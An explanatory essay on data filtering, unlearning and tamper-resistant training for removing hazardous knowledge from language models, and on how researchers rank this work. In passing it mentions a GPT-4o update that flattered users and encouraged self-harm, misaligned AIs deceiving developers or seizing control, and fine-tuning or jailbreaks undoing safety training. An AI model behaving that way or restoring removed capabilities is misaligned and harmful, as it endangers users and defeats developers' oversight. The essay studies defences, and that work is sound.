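# Data Filtering, Unlearning and Tamper Resistance: Why Safety Researchers Disagree About Their Priority

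## What the methods do and how research is prioritised

Knowledge shaping is any method that limits what an AI model knows or can do in a chosen domain. Safety researchers worry most about domains where expertise helps people cause mass harm, such as pathogen design, chemical weapons and attacks on computer networks. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, lists other ways to keep a model from helping people cause such harm. Developers can train the model to behave well, monitor its use and block what looks dangerous, or restrict who gets access. All of these approaches compete for the same researchers and money, and people in the field disagree about how much should go to knowledge shaping.

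### How a model comes to know things

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). It learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from a body of text that can run to trillions of tokens. At each token the training program computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss:

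θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the step size. A model can't predict the next word of a pharmacology textbook very well without learning some pharmacology, so it accumulates knowledge without anyone choosing which facts it learns.

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes facts and linguistic patterns as spread together across billions of parameters, which makes any single fact hard to inspect or change. A fact therefore has no single location where someone could later find and delete it. In the training runs behind *LMEnt* (2025), a toolkit for tracing facts from training text into a model, the model kept learning and forgetting facts until the end of pretraining.

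Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. Developers collect examples in which a user asks for something dangerous and the model declines, then train the model on them until declining becomes the likely response. This changes what the model tends to say but leaves most of what it learned in place. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, explain that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training draws them out in a usable form. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals) or a little more fine-tuning can bring out a suppressed capability. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*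 makes the same point about the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, which guard against dangerous answers without changing the stored knowledge.

A model that never learned the subject may be willing to answer, but its answer will be wrong. This looks like sturdier protection than refusal training, though a model might need to know a subject to recognise which questions to decline. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) varied the share of hazardous answers in the training data that were correct, from 30% to 100%, and kept the refusal examples the same. Models that learned more were better at refusing dangerous questions while still answering closely related harmless ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.54. Rathi and Radford found the reverse in a different setting, where models trained on data filtered to remove medical text responded better to refusal training on medical questions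 than an unfiltered model did. It is therefore unclear how much a model has to know to refuse well, but much clearer that refusals alone don't stop someone who can retrain the model.

### Four methods

Each of the four methods changes some part of the update rule above. Rathi and Radford's test case, removing medicine from a model while keeping biology, can illustrate all four. Medicine is a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for a dangerous one. They used a proxy because they could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. Medicine is also a fair test because it shares so much vocabulary and so many facts with biology that an imprecise method will damage both.

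Data filtering takes place before pretraining. The developer runs a classifier over the training text and removes whatever it flags, for example as medical. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for hazardous biology, in which a keyword search clears more than 90% of documents and a small language model classifies the rest. The second stage took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Rathi and Radford remove single tokens, so a biology article with a few lines on drug doses loses only those lines. Developers already use filtering. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight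 AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer may only discover that a filter has failed at the end of a long training run, and may then have to restart pretraining from scratch.

Unlearning starts from a finished model that already knows medicine. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) says that the goal is for the model to no longer show any knowledge contained in a chosen set of texts, but to perform as before on everything else. The crudest technique, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the training update, so that each step on a medical text makes the model worse at predicting it. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) instead pushes the internal activity that medical text produces towards a random pattern and holds the activity for other text steady. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026)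 calls RMU the most common baseline in tests of tamper resistance. A failed attempt at unlearning is easy to undo, because the developer can go back to the saved model and try other settings. However, the removal is often shallow. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning an "unlearned" model on the forgotten subjects brought its performance back to nearly the level of a model trained on everything, and concludes that the method had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

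Knowledge localisation acts during pretraining. The model trains on the medical text, but the developer controls which parameters learn from it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a few neurons and attention heads in every layer. Text confidently labelled medical updates only the reserved parameters, text confidently labelled harmless trains the rest of the model with the reserved part switched off, and text of uncertain status updates everything. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which should remove the medical knowledge. The method is designed to tolerate errors in labelling hazardous text. Medical text that slips past a filter trains the whole model, whereas here much of its effect is still confined to the reserved part. In their experiment, which removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model learned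 everything else 6% more slowly. Deleting the reserved part takes no time, but if the developer defined "medicine" wrongly, the remedy is again a new pretraining run. However, one run can produce many versions of a model. Roland and colleagues gave a model four removable modules, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible versions, where filtering would need 16 separate runs. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a variant that moves hazardous knowledge into removable parts of an existing base model, which would avoid the new run.

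Tamper-resistant training directly targets a property that developers using the other methods hope to get as a by-product. *TamperBench* (2026) defines tampering as modifying a model's parameters or internal representations, and tamper resistance is how much data, computing power and skill someone needs to restore a removed ability that way. Developers usually train for it after pretraining, by simulating the attack. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on medical text, as an attacker would, measures how much medical knowledge returns, and adjusts the original so that the same attack recovers less while knowledge of biology stays intact. Siddiqui and colleagues object that this requires a prohibitive amount of computing power and often fails against attacks even slightly different from the simulated ones. Glarou and Jaggi move the work into pretraining. They filter out medical documents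 and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, take one step of gradient ascent on some of the documents they removed. If this fails, the developer has to restart the whole run, whereas a failure in training applied after pretraining means repeating only that stage. It can also be hard to tell which methods have failed because, according to *TamperBench*, research groups test their defences with different attacks and different measures of success.

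### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a failure matters depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can read users' requests, block some of them, close accounts, and patch or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

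OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which is an open-weight model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. They can switch off any filter that came with it and fine-tune away its refusals, and the developer can neither see this happen nor recall the copies.

Much of the literature on knowledge shaping is about open-weight models because their users can remove any monitors. Whatever protection remains has to be in the parameters. For a hosted model, missing knowledge is an extra safeguard for when a jailbreak gets past the monitors. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls interventions before training "uniquely durable" because a user can't reactivate a capability that the model never learned. It also acknowledges that a user can supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search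 tool, and O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtered models use information supplied this way. The developer of a hosted model might notice someone pasting virology papers into the prompt, but nobody is watching the prompts given to an open-weight model.

### How research agendas are compared

Whether any of this deserves more researchers is a separate question from whether it works. Many people in AI safety approach it with three factors, importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* (80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation, and it calls the first two "scale" and "solvability") gives them definitions that multiply:

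good done per extra person = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra person)

Importance is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few people already work on the problem and how little money it already gets. It counts in a problem's favour because the first people to work on a problem tend to take the best opportunities.

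Suppose that solving the misuse of open-weight models would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that doubling the effort would solve a tenth of the problem, and that 100 people work on it now (all three numbers are invented). One more person is a 1% increase in effort, so adding that person would cut the risk by roughly 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 percentage points. A second researcher might accept every experimental result and the other two estimates, but think that solving the problem would cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points. Her estimate of what one more person achieves would then be ten times lower, which could move an agenda from the top of a list to the bottom.

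The framework has known weaknesses. It was designed to compare problems, and a research agenda is closer to a solution, so good estimates of what an agenda would achieve should replace the three factors when they are available. Neglectedness is the most contested factor. The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours gives it too much weight, and 80,000 Hours itself warns that neglectedness is a good sign only when others are ignoring a problem for bad reasons. It is also hard to measure here, because most unlearning research has been about privacy, and some of it carries over to safety even though it was not done with bioweapons in mind.

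People who agree about the experiments can still disagree about priorities because they worry about different threats. Those who fear an amateur misusing a downloaded model have good reason to care whether it contains virology knowledge, while those who fear AI systems pursuing their own goals have less. However, Barez and colleagues suggest that unlearning could also remove a model's knowledge of its own situation and training, which a misaligned system might exploit.

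The priority a person gives filtering also depends on when they expect the dangerous period to arrive. A better filter only helps models that nobody has trained yet, so someone who expects that period within a year or two may prefer monitors, which developers can add to existing models. If the period is further away, developers have time to train models on filtered data, but those models may be good enough to work out the missing knowledge for themselves.

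The value of work on filtering also depends on what other developers do. If the large developers are going to filter their data anyway, an extra safety researcher adds little. If even one developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with nothing removed, another developer's filtering may barely change what an attacker can do. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible.

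The useful way to argue about these priorities is to look for cruxes. Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, in *Crux*, define a crux for a belief as a second belief such that changing your mind about the second would change your mind a lot about the first. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, recommends looking for a crux that both sides share, because people who argue only about conclusions tend to get stuck, while experiments can often test the underlying beliefs. For example, a researcher might favour filtering because she thinks restoring the lost knowledge costs more than most attackers can afford. That belief is a crux only if learning that restoration costs a hundred dollars would change her ranking.

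In the dispute over knowledge shaping, the main cruxes are these:

- Does filtering take away more of a subject, or less, as models grow?
- Can a capable model rebuild the missing knowledge from what it still knows or from what a user puts in its prompt?
- How much data, computing power and skill does an outsider need to put the knowledge back?
- Would developers do this work anyway, without more safety researchers?
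- If a model durably lacked the knowledge, would the danger fall by much, given the other models and tools that the same people could use?

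## How the work is ranked and how much of it is done

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports what it calls the first expert ranking of technical AI safety research. The survey ran from December 2024 to March 2025 and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew about from a list of 105. Only 53 did. (Joe O'Brien, who led the survey, is not the Kyle O'Brien who led *Deep Ignorance*.) The methods that make up knowledge shaping ranked between the middle and the bottom of the list.

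### The survey and its scores

Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, where severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra money over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The survey team multiplied the two averages to get a score they called promise:

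promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 5 × 5 = 25. The team left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, so the ranking covers 76.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 2 |
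| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 |
| Data auditing, filtering and pretraining with human feedback | 4.00 (4) | 3.50 (4) | 14.00 | 38 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 12.19 | 51 |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 3.60 (5) | 2.80 (5) | 10.08 | 62 |
| Targeted modification of model behaviour, including unlearning | 3.00 (4) | 3.00 (5) | 9.00 | 67 |

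"Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks" is the closest match to knowledge shaping as a whole. Respondents saw it described as mechanisms in pretraining that stop a model from learning harmful tasks. Data filtering did better, but it shared a row with tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, using human feedback during pretraining, and data auditing, so we can't tell how much of the 14.00 is due to filtering. Unlearning also shared a row, with any precise adjustment of what a model says. "Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing" came 48th, but it seems to have meant protecting hardware.

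The top-ranked area, emergence and task-specific scaling patterns, covers forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. Most of the leading areas involve measuring or monitoring models. Respondents rated tests for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge twice as promising as preventing a model from acquiring such abilities. But defences against jailbreaks scored below data filtering, so respondents weren't simply favouring whatever protects a hosted model.

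### What five raters can show

The survey team listed "limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks" as the fourth most disputed area. They published the average and variance of its five ratings, which is enough to work out what the raters answered. The only whole-number answers that fit are 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 for importance, and either 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 or 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4 for tractability. So most of the five thought success would matter, but they split over whether $10 million would buy any progress. If one person had answered 4 instead of 1 on tractability, the area would have risen from 62nd to 51st.

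The comparison with other areas is even less reliable. Respondents chose whole categories of research and then rated the areas inside them. Filtering, limiting harmful abilities and unlearning were all in the category on training methods, so the same four or five people probably produced all three scores. Filtering scored higher than unlearning, 14 to 9, and those scores at least came from people with similar standards. Forecasting new abilities was in another category, and its perfect score for importance came from three people, who may have been more generous raters or keener on their own subject. The team couldn't check this because the survey was anonymous, and they ask readers to treat the results as directional.

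The ranking also depends on the definition of severe harm, which includes an event that kills 100 people. Someone who cares mainly about human extinction could accept every score and still order the list differently. The two-year, $10 million horizon counts against slow or expensive research, and pretraining experiments are often both. Agreement scores can also understate differences between areas, because the most important area can score at most five times as much as the least important one but might save a thousand times as many lives.

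The survey also predates the field's best-known experiment. It closed on 4 March 2025, and *Deep Ignorance* appeared that August, so respondents who gave tractability a 1 did so without seeing its results. Respondents to a repeat survey would probably rate filtering higher. It's less clear that they would rate unlearning higher, because much of the evidence since then has been about how easily outsiders reverse it.

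The survey is decent evidence that knowledge shaping was not a consensus priority in early 2025, but very weak evidence about whether the work should rank 38th, 62nd or 20th.

### Recommendations from institutions

Reports by international groups are more favourable to these methods, especially filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts but recommends no policies. It describes filtering as an effective way to prevent some unwanted capabilities, and says it seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. The drawbacks it lists are cost, labelling errors, damage to dataset quality, and the difficulty of deciding what counts as harmful across many languages and contexts. According to the report, unlearning can make a model substantially safer, though with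 the loss of some legitimate uses. The report adds that researchers have struggled to make unlearning persist through retraining.

They think more highly of filters that screen a hosted model's inputs and outputs, and describe them as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse. A developer of a hosted model would therefore have good reason to spend money on those filters first. A developer of an open-weight model can't rely on them, and Bengio and colleagues make their strongest claims for data filtering when they discuss open-weight models.

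*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) makes recommendations backed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. For biological and chemical weapons, its priorities include shared filters for pretraining data and unlearning that resists tampering, alongside studies of uplift and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. For open-weight models, they include careful filtering, which it says is at least as hard to remove after release as any other current safeguard. The priorities for cyberattacks include neither filtering nor unlearning. This fits a problem that Casper and colleagues leave open in their own agenda. Offensive hacking and defensive security draw on much the same knowledge, and it isn't clear that a filter can remove one and leave the other.

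None of this tells a funder how filtering compares with DNA screening. Both are on the list, and the list has no order.

Casper and colleagues' agenda contains 16 open problems for open-weight models. Three are about curating training data, three about unlearning and tamper-resistant training, and four about testing what happens when someone tampers with a model. The other six are about staged release and tracing models after release. In their November 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, named data curation as the leading candidate among measures a developer can take before training. They described tamper-resistant fine-tuning as promising but not yet robust.

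These endorsements are less independent than they look. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus and the first author of the 16 problems. He also belonged to the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gave feedback on the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, and co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, whose findings appear in all four documents. This isn't improper, since the people who know a small specialty are the ones who write its reviews. But the four documents share a contributor and much of their evidence, so they shouldn't count as four separate endorsements. The survey drew on a wider group of researchers, but very few of them rated these areas.

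### Staff and money

Arb Research, a research consultancy, maps the field every year. Its *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) has separate entries for unlearning, data filtering and reducing harm from open-weight models. An example of a more crowded agenda is "iterative alignment", the ordinary work of adjusting a trained model until it behaves well, which post-training teams at most large developers do. The review estimates its staff at more than 500 full-time equivalents and lists funding from most of the industry.

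Arb Research lists the funders of unlearning research as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian government AI safety institutes, and industrial labs such as Microsoft Research and Google. It names 16 researchers as examples for unlearning and 15 for monitors, classifiers and other safeguards that run alongside a model. Because these lists are only samples, they can't show which agenda is larger, but they suggest that unlearning has a recognisable community.

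The map's compilers excluded misuse and most of what they call capability restraint, and spent only about two hours on each entry. They were looking for work on AI systems that cause harm unintentionally, and they sorted the three agendas accordingly. The map lists unlearning as a way to stop an AI from hacking its supervisors or escaping confinement, and harm reduction for open-weight models as a response to the worry that someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first. A researcher who wants to keep virology knowledge from amateurs would sort the work differently and find different gaps.

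Some early funding for removing hazardous knowledge went to a dataset that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety backed nearly three years ago on the Manifund grant page *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*. He thought that removing hazardous capabilities would greatly reduce existential risk from malicious use, and that the timing was good because the US standards agency had just received orders to help write rules for powerful dual-use models. His main reservation was that the project had many parts to coordinate and a short deadline.

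### Whether unlearning is neglected

Multiplying importance by tractability leaves out neglectedness, the remaining factor in 80,000 Hours' framework. Casper called this kind of work neglected in 2023, and Kyle O'Brien accused open-weight developers in 2026 of underinvesting in it. The claim of neglect is easiest to doubt for unlearning.

Unlearning has a large academic literature. It starts from a finished model, so a university group can run experiments on modest hardware. Casper and colleagues cite 26 works that try to make unlearning or similar safeguards resist tampering, using approaches that range from pruning parameters to simulating attacks during training. They cite only seven that study how curating pretraining data could prevent unsafe capabilities. Their citations don't cover the whole field, but more work has probably gone into tamper resistance than into data curation. Since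 most of the 26 attempts have failed, another one doesn't look like a good use of research effort.

Barez and colleagues point out that most of the unlearning literature is about privacy. A method that works for privacy can be useless for preventing the misuse of dangerous knowledge. In a privacy case, someone typically asks a company to delete their records, and the company wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen them. The records are few and identifiable, and the person asking isn't trying to put them back. A developer worried about bioweapons has to remove a whole field of technical skill, spread over many documents, from a model that an attacker may own and retrain.

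Even safety-minded research has often aimed at something narrower than removing information. According to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, earlier methods aimed at properties such as resistance to jailbreaks or to probing (trying to read knowledge off a model's internal activity). A model can pass tests of these properties when the information is only suppressed. The essay proposes a stricter test, which is to fine-tune the model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget and check whether it starts getting other, unrelated forgotten facts right. If the information has been removed, relearning some facts shouldn't help the model recall the others.

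So fewer people are working on the safety problem than the size of the literature suggests. Even so, one more inventor of unlearning methods might not add much. Casper and colleagues report that papers on new defences often claim resistance to hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, whereas outside testers have found that the best methods last only several hundred steps. Examples and steps are different units, but the gap suggests that the field has more defences than rigorous tests of them. A researcher who attacks other people's methods, or builds a benchmark that developers trust, probably contributes more than one who proposes another method.

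Another oddity of tamper-resistant training is that it is popular in papers, but there is little sign of it in products. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025, each from a different organisation, and none mentioned it. Developers may have neglected the methods, or they may have looked at the results and decided that the methods don't work, in which case low adoption is a reason for caution.

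### Whether filtering is neglected

Filtering looks much more neglected in the published research. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2025) calls the question of whether it can keep unsafe technical abilities out of a model "intuitive yet understudied". One obvious reason is the cost of testing a filter, which requires training a model from scratch on the filtered text and usually another on the unfiltered text. Casper and Mindermann describe such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

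How expensive depends on the size of the model. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of text, that gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.1 × 10²² operations

If a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour (round numbers, for illustration), the run takes about 14,600 chip-hours and costs about $44,000. A well-funded university group can afford a few such runs. The $10 million in the survey's definition of tractability would pay for more than 200 of them, but it would cover less than a tenth of the cost of developing a leading model, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars.

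This may be what divided the five raters. Someone who expects results from small models to carry over to large ones will think $10 million can pay for a lot of useful research. Someone who thinks only experiments on the largest models count will think it buys almost nothing, and that an extra researcher outside the big laboratories can do equally little. If the second view is right, filtering is neglected in the sense that few outsiders work on it, but the shortage is of computing power, which hiring more people won't fix.

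Outsiders can do more than this suggests, though. They can build classifiers, label data, measure how often a filter errs, and use small models to find out which kinds of text give models which abilities. Casper and colleagues list that last question as unsolved. Most of this work costs little compared with a frontier training run.

Another objection is that the large laboratories are already doing the work. The Frontier Model Forum lists data filtering and unlearning as common mitigations, under "capability limitation", though with a caveat about their effectiveness. Casper and colleagues examined ten open-weight model families and found that the documentation for six mentioned curating data for safety. If companies with thousands of times more computing power are already filtering data, an academic who spends two years on it may rediscover what the companies' engineers already know.

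But developers document little about their safety filtering. The documentation for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 mentions it in one to three sentences. OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 give it a paragraph, and only IBM's Granite 3.3 has a dedicated section. Some of these passages are about data for later stages of training rather than pretraining data. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 doesn't mention filtering. A year later, Z.AI co-wrote the framework that names data curation as a leading measure. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may filter without writing about it. They also checked image and video generators, chosen because people use them to make deepfakes, and found that only the documentation for FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned safety filtering.

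When O'Brien and colleagues released *Deep Ignorance*, they similarly complained that some developers reported filtering for safety but none described how they did it. Without those details, when a filtered model retains a good deal of knowledge about the forbidden subject, outsiders can't tell whether filtering has reached its limits or the developer did it badly. Casper and colleagues note that model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed and how much computing power was used to remove it. Knowledge that a laboratory keeps private also doesn't help the developer of the next open-weight model, who may be the one that matters most.

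Companies may keep doing too little public work of this kind. Casper and colleagues judge that private developers have limited incentives to build strong safeguards for open-weight models. They add that the research is risky for researchers, because enough retraining defeats every safeguard and the rewards are modest. A shared filter is a typical public good, because any developer can use it and its maker gets little in return. Casper and Mindermann argue that developers could easily cooperate on filters, since they are simple to share and nobody gains from having weapons protocols in the training data.

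One more researcher therefore adds most by producing things others can use, such as an open filter for a particular domain, a published set of labelling errors, or a pair of models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, that others can attack. Inside a large laboratory, the same person would have the computing power for decisive experiments. How much they add there depends on whether the company would otherwise have hired someone just as good and whether it lets them publish.

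Even the open work might soon reach diminishing returns. A fifth good public filter for virology could add very little, even if the first was worth a great deal. Once a good filter exists, the constraint would be whether developers use it. Casper and Mindermann, writing about AI incidents in general, say that existing methods could have prevented many of them. More research money does little to get filters used unless some of it pays for adoption.

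## Three cases for giving the work priority

People who want more knowledge shaping would fund different things. Some want developers to filter training data before they try anything else. Others want a way to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Since autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, who led the best-known filtering experiment, has argued that the urgent problem is the harder one of stopping outsiders from restoring the knowledge or supplying it in a prompt.

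### Filtering first

O'Brien and colleagues made the case for filtering when they released *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. They complained that most safeguards for open-weight models were techniques borrowed from hosted models, which users could strip out by fine-tuning, sometimes without meaning to. They wanted developers to start with the training data instead. Rathi and Radford made a similar case in February 2026. Put together, the argument goes like this:

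1. Nobody can coax out of a model what it never learned. An attacker has to supply the knowledge, which is harder than unlocking it.
2. Once a model has learned something in pretraining, it is extremely hard to take out again.
3. Filtering is simple, and it costs little compared with the training run.
4. Few people have studied it in public, so there are probably easy improvements left to find.
5. So developers should filter hazardous text first, and researchers should put more work into filtering well.

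The argument for filtering over other methods is mostly that capabilities are hard to remove once a model has learned them. Rathi and Radford describe safeguards added later as a cat-and-mouse game, in which developers patch a model and attackers find another way in.

The claim that filtering is simple holds up well, at least for the experiment behind it. O'Brien and colleagues ran their two-stage filter, with a list of about 6,000 keywords, over more than 400 million documents in about a day and a half on 80 chips. A larger language model helped write the list and some of the classifier's training examples, but running the filter didn't require one. Their bluntest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents, and most measures of general ability barely changed. They think developers are more likely to filter too little than too much, and that building a better classifier is an ordinary engineering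 problem.

O'Brien and colleagues blame incentives as well as cost for how few people had tried filtering pretraining data. Companies with enough computing power don't like to describe their pretraining, partly because competitors would learn from it and partly because copyright holders might sue. O'Brien thought in 2025 that a lot of useful research would be easy to do. He wanted to know whether a filter could remove hacking knowledge without harming ordinary programming skill, and what would happen if a model were trained without any text about the methods researchers use to test and contain AI systems. He called for the safety community to put much more effort into pretraining research in general.

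None of these researchers thinks filtering is enough by itself. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish tamper resistance from tamper robustness, meaning the ability to withstand any amount of fine-tuning on good data. They claim only resistance, and hope it will be enough against attackers who can't get much data. Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument. Their classifier flags text about medicine, when ideally it would flag text that makes a model better at medicine, which isn't always the same text. They also worry that a large enough model could learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that a filter misses.

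Even then, they argue, filtering would help, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to work it out step by step in its written reasoning, where a monitor can catch it. This is a good argument for hosted models, but it doesn't apply to a downloaded model running without a monitor.

Some of the publicity was less careful. In a University of Oxford (2025) statement, Stephen Casper, the study's joint first author, said that the filtered model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities even after further training. The experiment doesn't quite support that, since fine-tuning restored some of the missing knowledge.

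### Removal first

Casper had set out a broader agenda in 2023, arguing that a model used for high-stakes work should know what the work requires and not much else. He called limiting a model in this way "scoping". A developer can scope a model by giving it only the abilities on an approved list, or by removing those on a forbidden list.

He began by observing that models are sometimes frustratingly good at things their developers have tried to make them bad at. He cited jailbreaks and new findings that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could completely undo safety training, which suggested that the training had only hidden what the model knew. He added that developers can't list every way a model might fail. It might contain a hidden backdoor, deceive its developers, or be misused in a way nobody has thought of. But if it lacks the relevant ability, it can't do much damage in any of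 these cases. He concluded that methods for making models forget deserved far more work than they were getting.

That argument is broader than the one for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues focused on a particular subject and kind of attacker, whereas Casper wanted protection against failures he couldn't name. The MP Sarah Edwards has since raised the idea in Parliament. At a hearing with the UK's AI Security Institute in October 2026, she asked why models for the public sector, where the tasks are often very specific, need to train on everything in the world.

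But the broad version would require developers to give up a lot. People pay for general models because they can do many different tasks, and developers who have to decide in advance what a model needs to know will often guess wrong. Casper accepted that many systems would need broad abilities, and said only that none needs to be able to do everything.

He also called data curation powerful and probably very underrated, and wrote that safety would essentially be solved if developers could be sure a model had never seen data from which it could learn something unsafe. But he expected developers to also need tools that work on the network itself. One commenter gave what is probably the best reason for needing them. Developers can delete particular documents that contain hazardous knowledge before training, but a model might also learn to carry out cyberattacks by combining many computer science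 textbooks, each of them harmless, which leaves no obvious document to delete. The commenter admitted that nobody knew whether unlearning could remove that sort of knowledge without damaging related knowledge.

Casper also set a high standard for success. A model scoped to exclude bioterrorism should fail a test on making pathogens, even in a rare language, under a jailbreak, or after fine-tuning on a small amount of relevant data. It should be little help to a would-be attacker who pastes in the relevant papers, but it should still pass a good high-school biology exam. Almost two years later, *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtering doesn't provide the resistance he wanted to information in the prompt.

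Fabien Roger made a narrower case for removal in 2024. He was mainly interested in facts, and in AI systems that might act against their developers as well as people who might misuse them:

1. Certain facts would help a person build a weapon, or help a misaligned AI take control away from its developers.
2. An AI built by current methods would struggle to rediscover some of these facts. It could rediscover others, but only through long reasoning that a monitor could read.
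3. Outsiders can test whether the facts have really gone from a model's parameters.
4. So a method that removes them would make powerful AI systems easier to control, and people could check that it worked.

The third premise makes his case unusual. Roger and Aghyad Deeb test for removal by retraining the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget and checking whether other, unrelated ones come back. The retraining also pushes the model to perform as well as it can, so it should expose a model that was only withholding the facts. Roger contrasts this with the much harder task of testing probes that check a model's internal activity for signs that it is planning a takeover.

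A reader objected that the test might be too strict. If someone removed every trace of the Harry Potter books from a model, what remained might reveal so much about the missing content that the model could reconstruct it from a little new information. The model would then fail the test even though the removal had worked. Roger replied that it isn't much comfort that the books were technically gone if an outsider can recover them with a little fine-tuning, because a determined person or a misaligned model might manage the same thing. He seems right for safety purposes.

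The bigger weakness is that the method he argued for didn't exist. None of the techniques he and Deeb tried removed much of what models had learned in pretraining. He suggested three ways forward. Researchers might learn enough about how models work internally to reverse memorisation. They might train a model on so many false facts about a subject that it could no longer distinguish them from true ones. Or, if removal proved too hard, they could filter the data. O'Brien and colleagues later tried something close to the second idea, mixing false documents about biology into the last part of pretraining. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on the documents often raised a filtered model's score on the hazardous material. They suspect that their documents were too haphazard to teach a coherent set of false beliefs, so a more careful attempt might do better.

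Roger didn't expect removal to work forever, because more capable AIs can figure out more for themselves. He thought it would fail against a radical superintelligence, but hoped it would help during the period when AI systems first become both very useful and very dangerous.

Roger was much more pessimistic about tamper resistance. He wrote that good resistance to fine-tuning is hopeless if an attacker has full access to the model and decent resources. He had seen existing defences break after small changes to the attack. Developers can often patch jailbreaks one at a time, and finding new ones takes real effort. Roger expected fine-tuning attacks to be much harder to patch, and he expected even a little effort to get an attacker very far.

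### Tamper-resistance science first

O'Brien's reassessment points almost exactly the other way. He published it in autumn 2026, probably in October. In the discussion underneath, he cited the Reuters story *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026), which came out on 24 October, and someone replied that the model's weights were due "next month". His argument is about open-weight models:

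1. Anyone who downloads a filtered model can fine-tune it on the missing material or put the material in its prompt.
2. Capable models now help even people who already have the information.
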